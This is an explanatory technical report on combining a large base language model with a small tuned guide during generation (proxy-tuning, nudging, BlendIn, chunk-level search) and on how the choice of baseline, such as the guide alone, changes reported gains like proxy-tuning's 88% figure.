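# Baselines that inference-time model combination must beat

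## How models are combined during generation

Inference-time model combination changes what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. A second model, usually much smaller, runs alongside the large one during generation and influences its choice of words. The second model has had training that the large one lacks, most often in following instructions. The goal is for the pair to behave like a large model that had the same training.

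Whether such a pair is worth running depends on what else the same person could have done with the same models. A simpler alternative of this kind is called a baseline, and the choice of baseline largely determines how impressive a new method looks. Which baselines are fair depends on what the methods do and what they need.

### Tokens, logits and tuning

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop step by step. The software can draw a token at random according to the probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

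The probabilities start out as raw scores. At each position the model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of a 32,000-token vocabulary, for which the output is 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e$, about 2.7. So adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities and subtracting logits divides them, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

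Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives an unfinished sentence about the capital of the United States as the typical prompt for a base model. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2026) describe this stage as "good autocomplete". Questions are awkward prompts for a base model because a list of further questions can be a plausible continuation.

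The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good answers. The data changes, but the objective is still next-token prediction. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Unlike base models, tuned models also learn a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's.

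### Why steer a model instead of tuning it

Developers usually combine models during generation because tuning a large one is expensive. The reinforcement-learning stage of Tulu 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, took 11,776 hours on H100 processors. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) cite this figure in *NUDGING* as the sort of expense they want to avoid. Developers have to repeat the tuning for every size of every model family. A small tuned model costs far less to make, and often somebody has already released one.

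The other reason is access, since nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model whose weights are private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* that steering needs only the model's predictions over its vocabulary, so a company could keep its weights private, publish the logits and still let customers adapt the model. Fei and colleagues add a case between these two reasons, in which an organisation wants to reuse its small tuned model when a strong new base model comes out.

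From here on, the large base model is the pretrained model whose output is being steered, and the guide model is the tuned model that steers it. Some methods also use the small untuned model, which is the guide before tuning. The combined system is all the models a method uses together to generate one text.

Methods differ considerably in how often the guide intervenes. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case using a gate. At each token, the large model proposes a candidate, which is kept if the gate is closed. If the gate is open, the token comes from some mixture of the two models. A method that intervenes at every token is the special case in which the gate is always open.

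### Logit arithmetic: proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning is such a case. The large base model, the guide and the small untuned model all process the same text, and each produces its logits for the next token. Liu and colleagues combine them as follows:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left[\,s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{guide}} - s_{\text{small-untuned}}\,\right]$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text that all three models share, and repeats the process. The contrast term, $s_{\text{guide}} - s_{\text{small-untuned}}$, is positive for tokens that tuning made more likely in the small model and negative for those it made less likely. The formula applies that shift to the large model. The equation comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for avoiding toxic text, in which the guide was called the "expert" and the subtracted model the "anti-expert".

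An example helps. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, imagine someone asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The guide responds with a place, as it should, but its small network does not single out the right city. The small untuned model spreads its probability over both cities and the year of birth. The large base model favours correct facts, though the year will do as well as the city. With invented logits the sum looks like this:

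| Next token | Large base | Guide | Small untuned | Contrast term | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| Wrong city | 0 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 2 |
| Year of birth | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

After softmax, the large base model alone assigns 26% probability to the right city and 71% to the year. The guide alone assigns 49% to each of the two cities. The combined system assigns 84% to the right city, because the contrast term lowers the year's probability without favouring either city, and the large base model's scores favour the right city over the other.

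Proxy-tuning needs logits over the full vocabulary from three models, which must share that vocabulary but need not come from one family. Commercial interfaces rarely return full logits. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so they used only multiple-choice questions and reweighted the four answer letters. Fei and colleagues, who compared proxy-tuning with their own method, took the top 100 tokens from each model and kept those on all three lists. They note that with five tokens per model, the lists may have no tokens in common.

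A weight $\alpha$ on the contrast term is optional:

$$s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{guide}} - s_{\text{small-untuned}})$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their main experiments. At 0 the guide has no effect, and larger values amplify whatever tuning did to the small model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the weighted formula to models that use knowledge of later events when forecasting from an earlier date. It replaces the tuned and untuned pair with two small models trained on different data. The paper also acknowledges that no value of $\alpha$ recovers the desired large model exactly unless the difference between that model and the available large model is a multiple of the difference between the small ones.

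### Emulated fine-tuning: the same sum, derived

Mitchell and colleagues arrived at this arithmetic from another direction, by asking what fine-tuning does in the first place. They treat it as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response, $r(x,y)$ a reward that says how good the response is, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before tuning. Fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

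$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model is the old one with each response scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

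$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Dropping it leaves the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the untuned model's. This is the implicit reward, and the tuned model is optimal for it. Anyone with both models can compute this reward, even if the tuned model never went through reinforcement learning, because the reward is derived from the finished model.

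Next comes the substitution. Take the implicit reward from the small pair, and put the large base model in the place of the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{combined}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small-untuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

Taking logarithms of this gives the proxy-tuning sum. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position, and softmax cancels such constants, so the two methods produce the same next-token distribution. Their purposes were different. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which abilities come from pretraining at scale and which from tuning at scale, so they also applied the sum in reverse, adding a large model's tuning to a small base model. They call the useful direction, a large base model with a small guide, up-scaling.

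The derivation shows that the combined distribution is the right one if the reward implicit in the small pair is the desired reward, but it does not show that the large model would have learned the same reward if fine-tuned directly. A large model might learn more than a small one from the same training data, in which case the combined system and the directly tuned large model would differ.

The proportionality above holds for whole responses, and turning it into probabilities would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Mitchell and colleagues approximate this by rescaling at each token so that the next-token probabilities add up to 1. This introduces no error when the reference model and the small untuned model are the same, because the two cancel and leave only the guide. When the models differ in size, the rescaling factor varies from one position to the next.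 An opening that leads only to poor continuations should be less likely for that reason, but the system has already committed to it by the time those continuations appear.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same shortcut in a simpler setting. The paper multiplies the predictions of one small model, GPT-2, after two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product should favour people who were both. Multiplying token by token gives too much weight to "a great guy", whose first words are likely after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan", which does better when complete answers are compared.

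### Token hand-over: nudging

In Nudging, the large base model generates the text, but the guide model supplies a word wherever the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) classes Nudging as a routing method, which fits because each piece of the text comes from one model or the other, and their logits are never combined.

Fei and colleagues built it on an observation about tuned models. Tuning mostly changes a small share of tokens, such as openings, transitions and formatting, and at those places the base model's probability tends to be spread thin. A low top probability is thus a cheap sign that a tuned model would have written something else. The procedure runs like this:

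1. Compute the large base model's probability for its most likely next token.
2. If that probability is at or above a threshold $\gamma$, let the large base model write its token, and return to step 1.
3. If it is below $\gamma$, have the guide write a short continuation, 16 tokens in the authors' version.
4. If the continuation reaches the guide's end-of-text token, append all of it and stop. Otherwise append only its first word, discard the rest and return to step 1.

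The recommended threshold is 0.3 or 0.4. The fourth step lets the guide control when an answer ends, since a base model may otherwise continue past the answer and generate new questions.

The guide supplies whole words rather than tokens because the large model can turn a single token into a different word. Llama-2 guides mostly opened their answers to maths problems with "Sure". Given only that token, the large base model often completed it to "Surely", and the answer that followed was usually worse. Taking everything up to the next space, here "Sure," with its comma, avoids this. It also lets models with different vocabularies work together, since they exchange plain text. The system discards a long stretch from the large model if it repeats earlier text, and stops if the guide supplies the same word three times in a row.

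Nudging needs only text and one probability per token from the large base model, and only text from the guide. It does not use a small untuned model. Each model receives the question in its own format, so the guide's usual chat template appears only in the guide's prompt.

The rule checks the large base model's certainty but never the guide's, which is an obvious weakness. Zhu and colleagues test the guide's certainty instead. Their gate multiplies how far the guide's output is from an even split by how rare the proposed token is across a collection of documents, and it opens only when the product is high compared with the last few tokens. The guide can therefore reject a proposed token only when the guide is confident.

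### BlendIn: a mixture at the uncertain positions

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, keep nudging's trigger, with a threshold of 0.4, and change what happens once it fires. Their method, BlendIn, averages the two models' distributions and takes the most likely token of the average:

$$P_{\text{blend}}(w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{guide}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{large}}(w)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is not the one in proxy-tuning. BlendIn computes it afresh at every uncertain position:

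$$\alpha = \frac{\hat p_{\text{guide}}}{\hat p_{\text{large}} + \hat p_{\text{guide}}} + 0.1 \cdot P_{\text{large}}(t_{\text{guide}})$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability a model gives its most likely token, and $t_{\text{guide}}$ is the guide's most likely token. The method caps the sum at 1. The first term gives more weight to the more confident model. The second adds a small amount when the large base model also gives the guide's top token a reasonable probability. Suppose the large base model gives its own top token 0.3, the guide gives its own 0.6, and the large base model gives the guide's top token 0.2. Then $\alpha$ is 0.67 + 0.02 = 0.69, which is the guide's share of the weight.

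If each model gives the other's top token zero probability, the formula scores the guide's token $\hat p_{\text{guide}}^2$ and the large model's token $\hat p_{\text{large}}^2$, both over the same denominator, so the more confident model's token scores higher. Nudging would have used the guide's token regardless of which model was more confident.

BlendIn needs probability distributions from both models, though only for the 100 most likely tokens, and it doesn't need a small untuned model. When the models come from different families, it mixes probabilities only for the tokens their vocabularies share, then rescales them. BlendIn averages the distributions, whereas logit arithmetic multiplies them. As Chan and colleagues explain, an average keeps tokens that are likely under at least one model, while a product keeps only those likely under both.

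*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, shifts the steered model's internal activations along a direction derived from the guide, instead of working at the token level. This requires access to the steered model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a commercial interface.

### Search: the small pair as judge

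Another family of methods leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged and selects among its outputs. The simplest, best-of-N, has the model write several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects more than once per response and uses the pair of small models to compute the scores.

Their algorithm is chunk-level beam search, and it has three settings. It keeps $W$ partial responses alive at a time. For each of them the large model samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens, which makes $WK$ candidates. The small pair then scores each candidate by the log-ratio from the emulated fine-tuning derivation, over everything written so far ($y'$):

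$$\log \pi_{\text{guide}}(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{small-untuned}}(y' \mid x)$$

The system keeps the best $W$ candidates, the large model extends them, and this repeats until the responses are complete. With $W = 2$ and $K = 2$, each round has four candidates, and the system keeps two. At the end, it returns the response with the highest score.

Most rewards are hard to apply to a partial response, but the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, so it can be computed at any point during generation. Zhou and colleagues show that, under the KL-constrained theory, the running total tracks how good the finished response is likely to be, and they use this to justify discarding candidates early. The score does not penalise drift from the large model's style, but every candidate is sampled from the large model, which limits the drift as long as $K$ is modest.

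With $W = 1$ and chunks long enough to hold a whole answer, the algorithm becomes best-of-N with the log-ratio as the score. With shorter chunks, it chooses more often, from once at the end to every few words. Computation grows with $W$ and $K$.

Search requires less access to the large model than logit arithmetic does, because it needs only sampled continuations of a given text, not probabilities. It still needs both small models. If the vocabularies differ, the system converts each chunk to plain text and tokenizes it again for the small models. Zhou and colleagues also steer large models that have already been instruction-tuned, so in their work "large base model" sometimes means only the model being steered.

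| Method | From the large model | Small models | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning | Full logits at every token | Guide and small untuned model | Required |
| Nudging | Text and its top probability | Guide | Not required |
| BlendIn | Most likely tokens with probabilities | Guide | Partial overlap |
| Chunk-level search | Sampled text | Guide and small untuned model | Not required |

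### One formula, two starting points

The proxy-tuning sum has three terms, and the order in which one adds them makes no difference to the result. It makes a great difference to how one describes it:

$$s_{\text{large}} + (s_{\text{guide}} - s_{\text{small-untuned}}) \;=\; s_{\text{guide}} + (s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{small-untuned}})$$

The left side describes a large base model that receives the effect of tuning, and the right side describes a small tuned model that receives the effect of scale. Liu and colleagues give both readings, and they compare the right-hand bracket to contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small pretrained model's scores from a large one's to get better text. In the Yo-Yo Ma table, that bracket is +1 for the right city, −1 for the wrong one and +1 for the year. Adding it to the small tuned model's scores of 3, 3 and 0 gives 4, 2 and 1, the same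 totals as before.

Each reading has a different baseline. If tuning had not changed the small model, the left-hand bracket would be zero and the combined system would be the large base model. If the large base model and the small untuned model made the same predictions, the right-hand bracket would be zero and the combined system would be the guide. Improvement over the large base model therefore measures the effect of the guide's tuning, and improvement over the guide measures the effect of the large model's size. In the invented example, the probability of the right city rises to 84%, from 26% under one reading and from 49% under the other.

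Nudging can also reduce to either model alone. With the threshold at 0 the large base model writes everything, and with the threshold above 1 the guide does. Search with $W$ and $K$ both at 1 is plain sampling from the large model, but no setting reduces it to the guide, because the guide only scores. The guide is still loaded in memory, though, and could answer the question by itself.

That practical point applies to every method here. Whoever runs a combined system has the large base model and the guide already, and can switch either one off for free. Neither comparison calls for extra data, extra access or extra computing, which makes them the least anyone should ask for. Other options take a little more work, and some of them may do better. The strongest feasible baseline is whichever scores best among those open to someone with the same model access, data and computing budget. The candidates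 are these:

- the guide model alone;
- the large base model alone, with nothing but the question;
- the large base model with in-context alignment, a fixed prompt of instructions and a few example answers;
- a combination that leaves out the small untuned model, such as a plain average of the large base model and the guide;
- one model with the combined system's computing budget, spent on extra samples and a choice among them;
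- the directly tuned large model, where somebody can get at the weights and pay for the training;
- for harmful requests, a model that has had safety tuning of its own.

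## How the starting point sets the size of the reported gain

Papers on model combination state their improvement in one of three ways, and all three need a starting score. Let $C$ be the combined system's score on a benchmark, $S$ the starting score, and $T$ the score of the directly tuned large model, meaning the large base model after its own fine-tuning. Then

$$\text{absolute gain} = C - S \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{C - S}{S} \qquad \text{gap closed} = \frac{C - S}{T - S}$$

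The experiment determines $C$ and $T$, but the researcher chooses $S$, usually the score of the raw large base model or the guide. Suppose the large base model scores 20, the guide 55, the combined system 60 and the directly tuned large model 65. Measured from the large base model, the combined system gains 40 points, triples the score and closes 89% of the gap to the tuned model. Measured from the guide, the same system gains 5 points, improves the score by 9% and closes 50% of the gap.

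Relative gain misleads most when $S$ is close to zero. Gan and colleagues compared BlendIn with nudging on XSTest, a safety benchmark, using a Qwen guide and a Llama large base model. On a sample of 100 prompts, nudging scored 0.03 and BlendIn 0.04, a difference of one prompt that the paper lists as a 33% improvement. On the full test set, the same pair scored 0.52 and 0.54, so the absolute gain doubled while the relative gain fell to about 4%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 50%" comes from an increase from 0.10 to 0.15 on the 100-prompt sample. Six of the nine comparisons on full test sets show no change to two decimal places.

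Gap closed is harder to inflate this way because it divides the gain by the improvement that direct tuning achieved. People also tend to remember this figure, and the best-known example comes from proxy-tuning.

### Where the 88% comes from

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Each size comes as a base model and as a Chat model, which Meta trained further with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues used the 7B Chat model as the guide and the 7B base model as the small untuned model, and with this pair they steered the 13B or the 70B base model. The 13B and 70B Chat models were the directly tuned references.

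The experiment had five tests:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of wins.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems, and the last number in the response counts as the answer.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a demographic group and asks it to continue. A classifier counts the toxic continuations, so lower is better.
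- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a common misconception. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of up to four options.
- In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, two trained classifiers check whether the answer is both true and informative.

No model saw worked examples, and all of them used greedy decoding. The Chat models, including the guide inside the combined system, received their chat template, while the base models received plain text. These are the results at 70B:

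| Test | Large base | Guide | Combined | Directly tuned | Gap closed from base | Gap closed from guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | undefined |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | meaningless |

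The scores come from Liu and colleagues. The two right-hand columns were calculated for this report from those scores, as were the other percentages in this subsection unless the text credits them to the paper. Liu and colleagues start from the raw base model and report only the average over the five tests, 88.1% at 70B and 91.1% at 13B. Recalculating these averages from the printed scores gives 87.3% and 91.8%, which is close enough.

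Measured from the raw 70B base, the 7B guide alone closes 91%, 32%, 100%, 52% and 107% of the gap on the five tests, an average of 76%. At 13B it averages 87%. So most of the 88% credited to steering the 70B model is what the 7B guide could already do on its own. By this measure, the combination adds about 11 percentage points over the guide alone at 70B and 5 at 13B.

The two versions of gap closed are linked by a simple formula. If the combined system closes a share $a$ of the gap from the raw base and the guide alone closes a share $b$, then

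$$\text{gap closed from the guide} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

On AlpacaFarm at 70B, $a$ is 0.972 and $b$ is 0.909, which gives 0.70. The correction is largest when the guide is already good. Raw base models score so low, largely because of how they are prompted, that almost any tuned model will look good by comparison.

Measured from the guide, proxy-tuning at 13B closes 19% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 36% on GSM and 26% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Changing the starting point also reverses a conclusion about size. Measured from the raw base, the average gap closed over these three tests is 85% at 13B and 72% at 70B, so proxy-tuning seems to work better on the smaller model. Measured from the guide, the averages are 27% and 42%, so it seems to work better on the larger one. The comparison with the guide is more useful to anyone who already has the guide. The 13B Chat model is only modestly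 better than the 7B one, so the guide alone closes most of the gap between the raw 13B base and 13B Chat.

The ratio doesn't work for two of the five tests. On ToxiGen, the guide and the directly tuned reference both score 0.0, so the denominator is zero. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the guide's 81.3 already beats the reference's 79.6, so the denominator is negative and the combined system's improvement to 85.1 comes out as −224%. Absolute gains make more sense here, and they are 3.8 points over the guide and 5.5 over the reference. Measured from the raw base, the same test's ratio is 121%, which enters the headline average. Capping it at 100% would lower the 70B average from 87% to 83%.

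Liu and colleagues report the guide's scores in the same table and note that the combined system beats the guide everywhere except for a difference of 0.1 on ToxiGen. They suggest that the TruthfulQA result may arise because steering preserves knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the margin over the guide varies widely. At 13B it is 0.9 points on AlpacaFarm, or about seven responses out of 805, and in the paper's code experiments the guide usually scores higher than the combined system.

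Starting from the guide also has a drawback, because the smaller denominator makes the ratio more sensitive to small changes in score. If the guide had scored one point higher on AlpacaFarm, the 19% at 13B would be −3%, and if it had scored one point lower, it would be 33%. A one-point change in the raw base's score barely changes the 95% measured from that base.

### Putting the guide at zero

Mitchell and colleagues used the stricter scale in their work on emulated fine-tuning. They set the small tuned model, the guide, at 0 and the large tuned model at 1, so a score is the fraction of the gap between the two that a method closes.

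They tested three model families, each with a small 7B model and a large base model: 65B for Llama 1, 70B for Llama 2 and 180B for Falcon. For each family they generated answers to 256 conversational prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 then judged each answer separately for factual errors and for how likely it was to satisfy a critical user.

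Averaged over families and datasets, a large base model with a small guide captured nearly 70% of the factuality gain that separates the small tuned model from the large one. The helpfulness gain was smaller but consistent. In the reverse combination, a small base model with a large model's tuning, helpfulness improved more than factuality. Both results fit the paper's view that factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining at scale, while helpfulness depends more on the scale of tuning. If so, the guide can't pass on much helpfulness that it doesn't already have. The measured share of the gain is slightly generous because Llama 1 had no tuned 65B model, so the paper used a tuned 33B model instead.

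Proxy-tuning, with a reported 88%, and Mitchell and colleagues' method, with 70%, use the same arithmetic, and for Llama 2 they used the same three models: the 70B base, the 7B Chat and the 7B base. The two percentages are on different scales, and because the tests also differ, they would not be directly comparable even on one scale. On the three proxy-tuning tests where the ratio makes sense, proxy-tuning's figure on Mitchell and colleagues' scale is 42%.

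A neighbouring field settled on the guide-like start years ago. In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model learns from labels that a small model produced. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard measure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

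"Weak" is the small supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. The weak score is the obvious zero point because a student that only matches its teacher has gained nothing useful. On this scale, two human researchers in a 2026 experiment at Anthropic recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5B chat model and a 4B one after a week working on the best earlier methods. Claude agents then reached 97% on the same problem.

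### When the large base model is the stronger one

The guide isn't always the harder comparison. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, apply the proxy-tuning formula to mathematical reasoning, with a guide that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their "recovery rate" is gap closed from the raw base. They also ran the guides as models in their own right, so anyone can redo the sum from the other start. The right-hand column here is new arithmetic:

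| Large base and guide | Test | Large base | Guide | Combined | Directly tuned | Recovery rate (from base) | From guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 7B guide | AMC | 47.5 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 76.8% | 7% |
| 14B, 7B guide | MATH500 | 63.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 94.4% | 58% |
| 32B, 7B guide | GSM8K | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 50.0% | 66% |

On AMC, a set of competition problems, the recovery rate falls from 77% to 7% when the starting point is the guide instead of the raw 32B model, because the combined system beats the guide by only 0.2 points. On GSM8K, the same word problems as GSM above, the raw model outscores the guide, so starting from the guide makes the gain look larger. A fair starting point is therefore whichever of the two models scores higher on the task.

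Another complication in the RAST figures is that the base models used greedy decoding, while every other score is an average over 32 runs with random sampling. This difference can affect the size of the reported gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran one 4B base model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. It solved 16.7% with greedy decoding and 10.0% on average with sampling.

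The raw base is also the right starting point for the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to know where in the text the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They let the base model write, but used the token chosen by its reinforcement-learned version wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems, with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. The guide here is the directly tuned model, so measuring from the guide would mean dividing by zero. Nobody is proposing the procedure as a way to avoid tuning, since it needs the tuned model to run.

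Even so, forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its score from 10.00% to 13.23%, about 35% of the whole gain. Measured from 13.23%, the token-borrowing method still closes about 86% of the remaining gap (also calculated for this report), so its result holds up. A method with a smaller lead might not beat this stronger baseline.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting all of this properly. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses the proxy-tuning sum to steer a 32B model with a 1.5B guide trained to produce long chains of reasoning. Averaged over six benchmarks, ThinkLogit improves on the large model by 21.5% and on the guide by 28.3%. The results table also shows the gain over the stronger of the two on each benchmark. The average of those gains, calculated here from the table, is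 13%.

The marking is most useful on the 2025 AIME, where the large model scores 8.3, the guide 18.8 and the combined system 19.2. The combined system more than doubles the large model's score, but it got one more answer right than the guide out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each).

The choice of reference model matters too, because a weak reference inflates the share of the gap closed, just as a weak starting point does. Measured from the large model, ThinkLogit closes 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. The 30% figure is the like-for-like comparison, because the guide comes from the same release as the second model and was trained on the same kind of data.

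### The strongest feasible baseline

The minimum baseline is the better of the guide and the large base model. Someone deciding whether to deploy a combined system should compare it with the strongest baseline feasible for them, which depends on their model access, data and computing budget.

| Access to the large model | Simpler options that remain |
|---|---|
| Full weights | The guide alone; the large model, plain or prompted; extra samples from one model; a plain average of the two models; direct fine-tuning, if the budget covers it |
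| Logits only | All of these except direct fine-tuning |
| Text only | The guide alone; the large model, plain or prompted; extra samples, with a vote or a small model to choose among them |

Fewer baselines are available as access to the model shrinks, but prompting is available at every level. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a curated prompt can be surprisingly competitive with instruction tuning, although such prompts tend to be long.

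Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 shows why the data available to a baseline matters too. They wanted to help GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions about news from after its training ended. They ran a Google search for each question, collected ten articles and trained a 7B model on the results to guide GPT-3.5. The guide scored 37.2%, GPT-3.5 alone 54.2% and the combined system 56.5%. The gain of 2.3 points over GPT-3.5, the stronger starting point, is real (they report $p < 0.0001$). But anyone with those articles could also paste the relevant passages into GPT-3.5's prompt, which needs no logits and no training. They don't report results for that option, which might well have done better.

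A baseline may be unfair if the intended user can't run it. The usual reasons are cost and access. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ThinkLogit, add private data, which may require a guide on the user's own device to do the steering. Mitchell and colleagues point to cost, because tuning Falcon's 7B model is affordable but tuning the 180B one often isn't. It would be unreasonable to tell these users that they should have fine-tuned the large model.

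The objection that tuning is "too expensive" is right about direct fine-tuning, and the word "feasible" already allows for it. But it doesn't apply to the other baselines, because a person who can't tune a 180B model can still run the guide alone, write a better prompt or draw more samples. The directly tuned model can also still serve as the top of the gap-closed scale, where it only marks how much there was to gain. And "too expensive" needs a stated budget, since whoever trains a guide specially for the task has used data and computing that could have gone elsewhere.

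Weak-to-strong research has a ratio for exactly this. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) reports performance gap recovered alongside an "outperforming ratio":

$$\text{outperforming ratio} = \frac{\text{excess error of the strong baseline}}{\text{excess error of the weak-to-strong model}}$$

The strong baseline is the large model fine-tuned directly on the available correctly labelled examples, however few. If the ratio is below 1, direct fine-tuning gives a better model and uses less compute. A method can recover most of the gap and still fail this test, because the gap is measured from the weak model and doesn't account for how much the same labels could have improved the strong one.

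### How much a weak baseline can inflate a result

Few studies directly measure how much the choice of baseline inflates a reported gain. Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026) do so in *When Are Predictions Enough?*, but for a different kind of combination. They tested whether it is better to combine the final predictions or the internal features of 21 deepfake detectors with frozen weights. Combining predictions is simpler, so the methods that do this are the baselines.

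The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, averaged over eight image generators. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In a pool of the six weakest detectors, features beat the best of three ordinary baselines (averaging, logistic regression and a small neural network) by 0.232. Adding stronger ways to combine predictions to the baselines, including gradient-boosted decision trees, cut the lead to 0.060. About three quarters of the original lead (0.172) therefore came from using weak baselines.

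That is the largest figure in the study, and it comes from a flawed test, because many of the test images were also in the combiners' training data. When Pereira and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the training data, the inflation fell to 0.096. When they instead held out one generator at a time and trained the combiner on the other seven, the inflation was at most 0.026 in each of four pools. In that stricter test, the weak pool's features did worse than the best prediction baseline by 0.102. Weak baselines and leaked test data each seem to have increased the inflation caused by the other.

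The study's numbers don't carry over to language models. A detector makes one decision per image, while a text generator makes hundreds of interdependent choices, and the study didn't test structured outputs of that kind. It also compares two ways of combining models, but this literature more often compares a combination with a single model. The procedure of trying several serious baselines before measuring the advantage does carry over.

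Pereira and colleagues picked the best baseline by looking at the test results, which, as they acknowledge, favours the baselines. Anyone deploying a system should make that choice on separate validation data. The 13% figure for ThinkLogit has the same bias, because it uses the stronger of the guide and the large base model on each benchmark. The bias is probably slight with two candidates, but it grows with every baseline added.

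## The guide model on its own

To test the guide as a baseline, researchers run it alone on the same questions. This takes only one extra run, but careless choices can make the guide look worse than it is. The guide should keep its chat template, which combined systems normally supply. It also needs suitable decoding settings, including a length limit that lets it finish its answers. It should get the prompt that works best for it, which may differ from the best prompt for the combination.

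Fei and colleagues gave every model in their nudging experiments the same short prompt. On the standard benchmarks, they used it to request step-by-step reasoning, partly because longer answers give the guide more chances to step in. This is a sensible way to show what nudging can do, but they didn't choose the prompt to maximize the guide's own score.

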